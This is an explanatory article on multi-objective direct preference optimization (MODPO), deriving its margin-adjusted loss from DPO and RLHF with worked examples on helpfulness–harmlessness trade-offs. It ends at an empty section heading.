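# Multi-objective DPO with auxiliary reward margins (MODPO and related losses)

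## Preference data, rewards and direct preference optimization

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgments when the developer cares about more than one quality of its answers. The usual two are helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict on some prompts. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers the question in a complete and organized way. Annotators should pick the full answer if they judge only helpfulness and the refusal if they judge only harmlessness. To train a single model on both sets of judgments, the developer needs a way to weigh one against the other.

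*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MODPO, which trains the model on the preference labels of one objective, without reinforcement learning. It includes the other objectives by subtracting, inside the training loss, a weighted difference between the scores that separate reward models give to the two responses in each pair. The loss is a small change to that of direct preference optimization (DPO), so much of MODPO can be understood from the derivation of DPO.

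### Preference pairs and separate labels

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the response that annotators preferred, $y_w$, and the other response, $y_l$. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 361,903 such comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. Their crowdworkers first marked whether each answer was safe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm, so accurate instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful. Zhou and colleagues took the data for their safety experiment from *BeaverTails*.

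Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they chose the better answer overall. On responses from the first round of training, agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, against 61.65% for the single question. A plausible reason is that the single question leaves each annotator to weigh helpfulness against safety, and they weigh them differently. The gain is modest, and separate labels don't seem to guarantee it. In BeaverTails, agreement on the separate labels was 62.39% and 60.91%, about the same as Dai and colleagues found for the combined label, though the comparison is rough because the annotators and data were different.

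The better argument for separate labels is that they let the developer choose the trade-off after annotation, whereas a combined label fixes it during annotation. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later dataset with both kinds of label on the same pairs of answers. After training with separate labels, a model built on Llama 2 gave answers that beat the starting model's on harmlessness 94.0% of the time and on helpfulness 87.4% of the time. With combined labels, the figures were 88.6% and 84.3%. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. The dataset is still commonly used for testing, and *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses it for the same two objectives.

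### The Bradley-Terry model and reward models

A label records only which response won. To get from wins to scores, most work in this area assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

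If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. The chance that the higher-reward response is preferred rises to 73% with a difference of 1, 88% with a difference of 2 and 95% with a difference of 3. Rewards in this model are therefore measured in log-odds, and doubling all of them changes the predicted probabilities. Adding the same amount to both responses' rewards changes nothing, which is why *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) can describe a reward as a relative score.

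Annotator agreement rates give a rough idea of how large reward differences should be. If the 62.39% for helpfulness in BeaverTails is the chance that two annotators pick the same response, and every pair is equally hard, then each annotator picks the better response about 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1. Real pairs surely vary in difficulty, and a mixture of obvious pairs and pairs on which annotators choose at random would give the same agreement rate. In either case, a reward model that is nearly certain about most pairs does not match the labels.

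A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model itself, with an added layer that outputs a single number, and fit its parameters $\phi$ by maximum likelihood on a set $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss falls as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the dispreferred one. Reward models are useful but far from exact. Dai and colleagues trained one for helpfulness on all three rounds of their data, and its rankings matched the annotators' on 73.95% of test pairs. The figure for their corresponding harm model was 70.44%.

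### Reward against distance from the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward model as something to maximize. Training starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

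The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without the penalty the trained model may collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

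This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing $r$ in terms of $\pi^*$ and putting it back into the objective gives, for each prompt,

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

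The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best model.

The best model is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. The odds between two responses equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. This multiplier is sensitive to $\beta$. With $\Delta r = 1$, it is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, their default.

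However, the formula doesn't directly produce a trained model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. RLHF instead approaches the optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current model, scores them and adjusts the model towards those that scored well.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

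$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so the term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

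Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for a given text. The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ by the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The quantity

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is the implicit reward: the trained model, compared with the reference model, itself serves as the reward model. Putting implicit rewards in place of the scores in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, an average over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$:

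$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of preference pairs. At the first step the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero, the predicted preference is 50% for every pair, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the KL constraint enters through the reference model in the probability ratios, so the loss has no separate KL penalty.

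Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios of this kind can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Two rewards that differ only by such a term imply the same preferences and the same best model, and each family of such rewards contains exactly one member that has the form of an implicit reward.

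DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum and assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the preference pairs adequately cover the responses the model might give. Because DPO never samples new responses during training, Rafailov and colleagues advise using the model that produced the pairs as the reference or, if it is unavailable, one fine-tuned on the preferred responses. Their experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. For dialogue, they found no PPO model that improved on its base model, so they used the best of 128 samples as a rough substitute for PPO, which makes that evidence less direct.

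*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) motivates DPO by noting that a poorly trained reward model can harm every later step. MODPO only partly avoids this problem, since it usually relies on reward models for its additional objectives.

### Several objectives

The derivation so far has room for one reward, and the developer in the opening example has two. The common answer is to add them up. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that sum to one, the objective becomes

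$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In a hypothetical scoring of the serial-killer prompt, the full answer leads by 2 on helpfulness and the refusal leads by 3 on harmlessness. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the full answer's overall lead is $2w - 3(1-w)$, so the refusal scores higher whenever $w$ is below 0.6.

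People disagree about the right weights, so Zhou and colleagues aim for a collection of models, one for each setting of the weights, from which a user can choose. Ideally these models lie on the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Maximizing the weighted sum with positive weights produces such models, because any model that did better on one objective and no worse on the rest, at the same divergence from the reference model, would have a higher weighted sum. The divergence must be the same because a model can often gain reward by moving further from the reference. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare both reward and divergence when they evaluate MODPO against reinforcement learning.

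People's values may not add up in this way, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can always outweigh some harm. Dai and colleagues instead maximized helpfulness under the constraint that average predicted harm stay below a threshold, using a penalty that adjusts automatically during training. They compared this with seven fixed penalties on harm, from 0.01 to 100 times the weight of helpfulness. The extreme settings sacrificed one objective to the other, and the moderate ones (1 and 2) still fell short of the adaptive method in GPT-4's judgment. This is decent evidence that a good fixed weight is hard to find, but weaker evidence against weighted sums in general, since in theory the solution of the constrained problem also maximizes a weighted sum for some fixed penalty.

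Those seven runs are an example of multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which optimizes the weighted sum by reinforcement learning. MORLHF needs a reward model for every objective and has to sample and score new responses throughout training. PPO usually also trains another network to estimate the expected reward. Zhou and colleagues add that conflicting objectives make reinforcement learning, already unstable, harder to control. Each run yields a model for one setting of the weights, so a front of six models takes six runs. MODPO also needs one run per setting, but it avoids the sampling and reinforcement learning, which Zhou and colleagues say cuts the computation to about a third. It also needs no reward model for the objective whose labels it trains on.

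## How the margin follows from the multi-objective optimum

MODPO's loss follows from the same steps as DPO's, but starts from a weighted sum of rewards instead of a single reward. The derivation has one more step because the annotators' labels reflect only one term of the sum. The objective they judged is called the labelled objective, with reward $r_k$ and weight $w_k$. The other terms use auxiliary rewards, which are scores from separate reward models or rules.

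### From the weighted sum to the loss

The weighted objective has the same form as the single-reward objective, so its best model is again the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the weighted sum gives

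$$w_k r_k(x,y) + w_{-k}\cdot r_{-k}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $w_{-k}\cdot r_{-k}$ is the weighted sum of the auxiliary rewards alone.

In DPO, the reward on the left is also the reward that determines the annotators' choices. Here it isn't. Annotators who judged only helpfulness ignored harmlessness, and they knew nothing about the weights, so their choices depend on $r_k$ alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore isolate it:

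$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - w_{-k}\cdot r_{-k}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)\Big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs the difference between this reward for $y_w$ and for $y_l$. As in DPO, the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels. Two abbreviations make the result easier to read. The first is the difference in log-ratios,

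$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and the second is $\Delta r_i = r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)$, the difference in reward $i$ between the two responses. The probability that annotators prefer $y_w$ on the labelled objective is then $\sigma(z)$, with

$$z = \frac{1}{w_k}\big[\beta h - w_{-k}\cdot\Delta r_{-k}\big]$$

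Up to this point $\pi$ is the unknown optimum and the auxiliary rewards are the true ones. The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimum and the available reward models in place of the true auxiliary rewards. Maximum likelihood on the preference pairs $\mathcal{D}_k$ of the labelled objective gives the MODPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,h_\theta - \underbrace{\frac{1}{w_k}\,w_{-k}\cdot\Delta r_{-k}}_{\text{margin}}\Big)\Big]$$

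At the optimum, $\beta h$, the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, equals their difference in the whole weighted sum. Subtracting the auxiliary part leaves $w_k\Delta r_k$, the labelled objective's contribution. Dividing by $w_k$ then gives $\Delta r_k$, the difference on the scale annotators used to choose. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.25 and one response leads by 1 in helpfulness, the lead adds only 0.25 to the weighted sum, but annotators still prefer that response 73% of the time.

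We can also get the factor $\beta/w_k$ by dividing the original objective by $w_k$. This doesn't change which model is best, and the problem becomes maximizing $r_k$ plus a rescaled auxiliary reward, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta/w_k$. MODPO is DPO for this rescaled problem, with the auxiliary part of the reward already known. When $w_k = 1$, the other weights are zero, so the margin disappears and the loss is exactly DPO's.

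It remains to check that minimizing the loss recovers the optimum. Suppose that annotators prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both $h$ and the auxiliary differences, and so of $z$. The average loss on this pair is therefore $-p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z)$. Its slope in $z$ is $\sigma(z) - p$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(z) = p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model this means $z = \Delta r_k$, or equivalently

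$$\beta h = w_k\Delta r_k + w_{-k}\cdot\Delta r_{-k}$$

This is the weighted sum again, and a model that satisfies it for every pair of responses is the optimum.

### Any function can be subtracted

A fixed term inside the loss might seem to restrict the preferences that the model can fit. Zhou and colleagues show that it doesn't. Their Proposition 1 takes any function $g(x,y)$ and states that every reward function can be written, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, as

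$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - g(x,y)$$

for some model $\pi$.

The proof adds $g$ to the reward before applying DPO's formula. The sum $r + g$ is itself a reward, so it has a best model, $\pi_{r+g}$, and

$$r(x,y) + g(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{r+g}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Moving $g$ to the right and $\beta\log Z(x)$ to the left gives the required form, because $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. MODPO is the case where $\beta/w_k$ replaces $\beta$ and $g$ is the weighted auxiliary reward divided by $w_k$. As in DPO, the reference model must give every response nonzero probability. The uniqueness result of Rafailov and colleagues also carries over when applied to $r + g$, so for a given $g$, exactly one model fits a given set of preference probabilities.

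The proposition holds for any $g$, even a count of commas or a random number attached to each response. For each $g$, some model fits the helpfulness labels perfectly, though a different $g$ gives a different model. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the auxiliary rewards are good. The proposition also allows the fitting model to be any conceivable model, so a particular neural network might not be able to represent it.

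### Two stages and two lines of code

Training has two stages. The developer first obtains the auxiliary reward models by fitting them to data for the other objectives or reusing existing ones. The developer then chooses the weights and trains a language model on $\mathcal{D}_k$ with the MODPO loss, and repeats this stage for every other setting of the weights.

The first stage happens only once, because MODPO reuses the same auxiliary reward models for every setting, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes. The auxiliary scores depend on the text of the responses, not on the model being trained, so a developer can also compute each response's scores once and store them. A new setting changes only how the scores are combined.

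The derivation requires preference pairs for at least one objective. If there are none, Zhou and colleagues suggest labeling pairs of responses at random and moving all the real objectives into the margin.

In code, the change from DPO is very small. The pseudocode by Zhou and colleagues adds two lines to a standard DPO implementation. In slightly different notation, they are:

```python
margin = (aux[yw] - aux[yl]) @ w[1:]
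logit = (beta * h - margin) / w[0]
```

Here `h` is the difference in log-ratios, `aux` holds one column of scores per auxiliary reward, `w[0]` is the weight of the labelled objective, and `w[1:]` holds the other weights. The loss is the negative log-sigmoid of `logit`, as before. The variable `margin` in the code is the weighted difference before division by $w_k$, so dividing it by $w_k$ gives the margin in the formula. At $w_k = 0.1$, a value of `margin` logged during training is one tenth of the formula's margin.

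### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the reference model gives them equal probability. Response A is very helpful but harmful, and scores 2 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness. Response B scores 1 on both. Response C is safe but useless, and scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness.

With $\beta = 1$ and both weights at 0.5, the weighted sums are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 5.37. The best model therefore gives A a probability of about 0.19, B 0.51 and C 0.31.

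Now let helpfulness be the labelled objective. Annotators compare A with B and prefer A about 73% of the time, since A leads by 1. The reference model treats A and B equally, so $h$ is just the log of A's probability divided by B's. At the optimum this is $0 - 1 = -1$. The harmlessness difference is $-2 - 1 = -3$. Putting both into the formula gives

$$z = \frac{1}{0.5}\big[1\times(-1) - 0.5\times(-3)\big] = 2\times 0.5 = 1$$

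which is the helpfulness difference between A and B. The other pairs work out in the same way:

| Pair | Helpfulness difference | Harmlessness difference | $h$ at the optimum | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| A, C | 2 | −3 | −0.5 | 2 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Annotators usually prefer A to B, yet the trained model gives B more than twice the probability of A. Plain DPO on the same labels would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The margin accounts for the whole difference between the two models. Before training, when $h = 0$, MODPO's logit for preferring A to B is already 3, which predicts that 95% of annotators prefer A. Only 73% do, so training must lower A's probability relative to B's.

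The two objectives can also swap roles. Suppose annotators judge harmlessness, and the margin comes from helpfulness. For B against A, the difference in log-ratios is $h = 1$ and the helpfulness difference is −1, so $z = 2[1 + 0.5] = 3$, which is B's lead in harmlessness. The optimum is the same whichever objective has the labels.

### When MODPO and MORLHF share an optimum

Zhou and colleagues claim that MODPO is guaranteed to produce the same optimal models as MORLHF. The algebra supports this if five things are true:

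- Annotators choose between responses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- The auxiliary rewards are correct.
- The preference pairs cover the responses that the model can give.
- The model is able to represent the optimum.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

MORLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model and the auxiliary rewards as heavily as MODPO does, so errors in either tend to affect both methods alike. Gaps in data coverage, limits on what the policy can represent and incomplete training are more likely to make their results differ.

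**Bradley-Terry labels.** Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. No set of rewards can produce this cycle. Each logit is a difference between the rewards of two responses, so the three logits around the cycle add up to zero, but matching the labels would require a sum of about 3. If the dataset has equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit sets all three logits to zero, and the trained model then depends only on the auxiliary rewards. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same labels would also give A, B and C equal rewards, so MORLHF would reach the same model. However, that model can't be interpreted as the best one for the annotators' preferences, because the method has discarded all of those preferences.

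If the auxiliary reward models are wrong, minimizing the loss gives the best model for the true labelled reward plus the wrong auxiliary rewards, at the same weights. MORLHF with the same reward models would have the same errors in its objective.

The loss constrains only the relative probabilities of responses that appear in the pairs. If the dataset for the example compares only A with B, it fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of C, so the model can give C a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 with the same loss. Adding comparisons between B and C fixes all three probabilities, because the ratio of A to C follows from the other two ratios. The dataset therefore doesn't need every pair, but a chain of comparisons has to connect all the responses. No real dataset comes close to this for free-form text, so the probabilities of most responses depend on how the network generalizes.

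MORLHF has an advantage here. If a fourth response, D, is extremely harmful but appears in no preference pair, a good harmlessness model would give it a very low score. MODPO never uses that score, because it queries the auxiliary rewards only for responses in the dataset. MORLHF would use it as soon as the model being trained produced D. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this in their safety experiment by using the model that generated the BeaverTails responses as their reference model. The pairs are therefore representative of the model's outputs at the start of training, but less so as the model changes.

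The minimum at $z = \Delta r_k$ assumes enough labels to reveal the preference probabilities, with A winning about 73% of its comparisons with B. If the dataset contains this pair only once, with A preferred, the loss on it keeps falling as $z$ grows and has no minimum. A flexible enough model, trained long enough, would make A far more likely than B, and the margin would only shift the value of $h$ at which the loss reaches any given level. With a limited number of labels, full optimization can therefore defeat the purpose of the method. The reward models in MORLHF have the same weakness because they minimize the same kind of loss, but the developer can stop training them early and still optimize the language model fully. DPO and MODPO fit the reward and optimize the language model in a single training run, so the developer cannot stop one early without also stopping the other.

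*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the best RLHF model gives each preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the dispreferred response, because the KL penalty then outweighs the reward. If MODPO needed the same condition, the example would violate it, since MODPO's optimum there favours B over A even though most annotators prefer A.

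However, the condition doesn't seem to be necessary when labels are plentiful, because the average loss on a pair is lowest at $z = \Delta r_k$ whichever response the reference model favours. Yang and colleagues prove that when a pair has labels in only one order, raising the preferred response's probability beyond the RLHF optimum lowers the loss. This is true whether or not their condition holds, so their argument is better read as a warning about scarce labels. They also point out that DPO's updates weaken as a model moves away from its reference, so a model that starts out strongly favouring the wrong response may stop improving before its ranking changes. This is a reasonable worry about incomplete training, and it doesn't depend on the proof.

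### Limits on what the model can represent

DPO's derivation assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to any responses. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and changing them to make one response more likely alters the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what DPO does when the optimum lies outside the set of models that the network can represent.

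Of the models the network can represent, DPO picks the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. If the network can represent the true reward, these counts make no difference, as long as the pairs cover the responses. If it can't, the counts determine which errors matter most, and DPO may pick a poor model.

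Their counterexample has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable parameter $\theta$. The model gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference model has $\theta = 0$. Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best one. If nearly all comparisons in the dataset are between the first and third responses, DPO increases $\theta$, because annotators usually prefer the first. The best response becomes less likely, and the average reward falls below the reference model's.

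Gopalan and colleagues prove this for large $\beta$, where the model stays close to the reference, but it also happens at $\beta = 1$. If almost all the labels compare the first response with the third, DPO moves $\theta$ to about 1. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF with the correct reward could not lower the average reward, because it could always stay at the reference model. If most comparisons were between the first response and the second, DPO would move $\theta$ in the right direction.

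The example is convincing because its conditions favor DPO. Labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the exact minimum, and the reference model gives every response a probability of one third. Earlier work had focused on whether the reference model covers all responses well enough, and the example shows that such coverage isn't sufficient.

AuxDPO, the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number, which the loss adds to that response's implicit reward. These numbers are unrelated to the auxiliary rewards in MODPO. A penalty restricts them to changes in reward that would not change the RLHF solution, at least when the model stays near the reference. The numbers can then account for the part of the reward that the network can't represent.

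In their experiments, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons across three models and two benchmarks. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained it on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains are large but don't establish that limited representation was the cause, because AuxDPO's thousands of extra trainable variables could also help by absorbing noise in the labels.

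The paper covers only DPO, so any conclusion about MODPO is an inference, though it seems a safe one because the argument barely changes. The rewards MODPO can express for the labelled objective are those DPO can express, scaled by $1/w_k$ and shifted by the auxiliary term. The network has to represent the weighted sum, and whether it can depends on the weights.

The A/B/C example shows this if we apply the one-parameter model of Gopalan and colleagues, which gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At equal weights, $\theta = -0.5$ gives exactly the optimum of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31, so MODPO finds it regardless of which pairs are common. This match is a coincidence of the numbers and doesn't occur at any other pair of weights. For example, the model can't represent the optimum for helpfulness alone.

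At a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the unrestricted optimum would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. With this one-parameter model, MORLHF could at best reach about 0.38, 0.29 and 0.33. MODPO's result depends on which pairs the dataset contains. It settles near 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 if nearly all the labels compare A with C, and near 0.12, 0.61 and 0.27 if nearly all compare B with C. B's probability differs by a factor of almost seven between the two cases, even though the labels and auxiliary rewards are perfect in both.

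A real network is far more flexible than a one-parameter model, and nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect for MODPO. Still, it gives a reason to expect some models along a front to be closer to their optimum than others, even with the same data and training.

### When the labelled objective has little weight

The loss divides by $w_k$, so it is undefined when the labelled objective has zero weight. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) therefore states MODPO only for weights above zero and up to one. MORLHF allows a zero weight, which removes that reward from the sum.

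As $w_k$ shrinks, the labels contribute less to the optimum $\beta h = w_k\Delta r_k + w_{-k}\cdot\Delta r_{-k}$, and the best model approaches the one for the auxiliary rewards alone. The loss, however, becomes more sensitive to errors in $\beta h$. With a helpfulness weight of 0.01 in the example, the optimum for the pair A, B is $\beta h = 0.01 - 2.97 = -2.96$. If the annotators had no preference between A and B, it would be −2.97. The labels therefore move the target by only 0.01, while an error of 0.1 in $\beta h$ changes the logit by 10.

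Before training, the logit for this pair is 297, compared with 3 at equal weights. The loss is practically zero if A is labelled as preferred and 297 if B is. If the dataset contains the pair only once, with A preferred, the gradient is close to zero and training barely moves the model away from the reference on that pair, although harmlessness counts for 99% of the objective. The label therefore determines whether the model learns anything from the pair, even though it was supposed to have almost no influence.

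Zhou and colleagues avoided the extreme cases. For long-form question answering, the smallest weight they gave the labelled objective was 0.1, which multiplies the logit by ten. For safety, where helpfulness was the labelled objective, they wanted a model with no weight on helpfulness and got it without using the MODPO loss. They had already trained a model on harmlessness labels with DPO, and its implicit reward was their auxiliary reward for harmlessness. That model is the solution when harmlessness has all the weight, and MODPO should approach it as the weight on helpfulness goes to zero, so the front has no gap at that end.

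Because of the symmetry in the worked example, a developer with preference pairs for both objectives can instead train on the labels of whichever objective has the larger weight. This keeps $w_k$ at 0.5 or above, so the loss never multiplies the logit by more than two. It also requires a second auxiliary reward model, because each objective supplies the margin on one half of the front.

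## What the margin changes in a training step

In the worked example, MODPO's optimum favours B over A even though most annotators prefer A. However, a label for A never moves the model towards B, whatever the auxiliary rewards are. The gradient of the loss shows why, and how training can still reach the optimum.

### The gradient for one pair

For a single labelled pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$ with $z = \frac{\beta}{w_k}h - m$, where $m$ is the margin. Its derivative with respect to $h$ is

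$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\big[-\log\sigma(z)\big] = -\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\sigma(-z)$$

Multiplying this by the gradient of $h$, which is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, gives the gradient for the network's parameters.

The derivative is always negative, so a gradient step on this pair always raises $h$. This makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, even if the auxiliary rewards strongly favour the latter. The margin affects only the size of the step, through the weight $\sigma(-z)$. This weight is the probability that the loss currently assigns to the opposite label, so the step is larger when the observed label is less expected.

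In the example, $\beta = 1$, both objectives have a weight of 0.5, and A scores 3 lower than B on harmlessness. If annotators preferred A, this is a conflict pair, meaning that an auxiliary reward is higher for the response they rejected. Its margin is −3, so before training $z = 3$ and the step weight is $\sigma(-3) = 0.05$, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. If A had instead scored 3 higher on harmlessness, the two objectives would agree, and this agreement pair would start with a step weight of 0.95, about 20 times that of the conflict pair.

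| $h$ | Conflict pair (margin −3) | Plain DPO | Agreement pair (margin 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

DPO's step weight is 0.5 at $h = 0$. A margin moves this point to where $\beta h$ equals the weighted auxiliary difference, which is $h = -1.5$ for the conflict pair and $h = 1.5$ for the agreement pair. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar gradient for a related loss and interprets it the same way.

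The factor $\beta/w_k$ multiplies the steps for all pairs equally. At equal weights, it makes them twice as large as in DPO with the same $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size, so a constant factor mostly cancels out. The relative weights of the pairs don't cancel, and they determine which labels the model learns from.

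These relative weights become extreme when the labelled objective has little weight, as in the earlier case with $w_k = 0.01$. Even at $w_k = 0.1$, the conflict pair starts at $z = 27$, with a step weight of about $2\times10^{-12}$, while the agreement pair's is almost exactly 1. This setting is realistic, since *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* also trained models at a weight of 0.1. However, the effect depends heavily on the scale of the auxiliary reward. With a harmlessness difference of 0.3 instead of 3, the conflict pair would start with a step weight of 0.06.

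### How opposite labels reverse a pair

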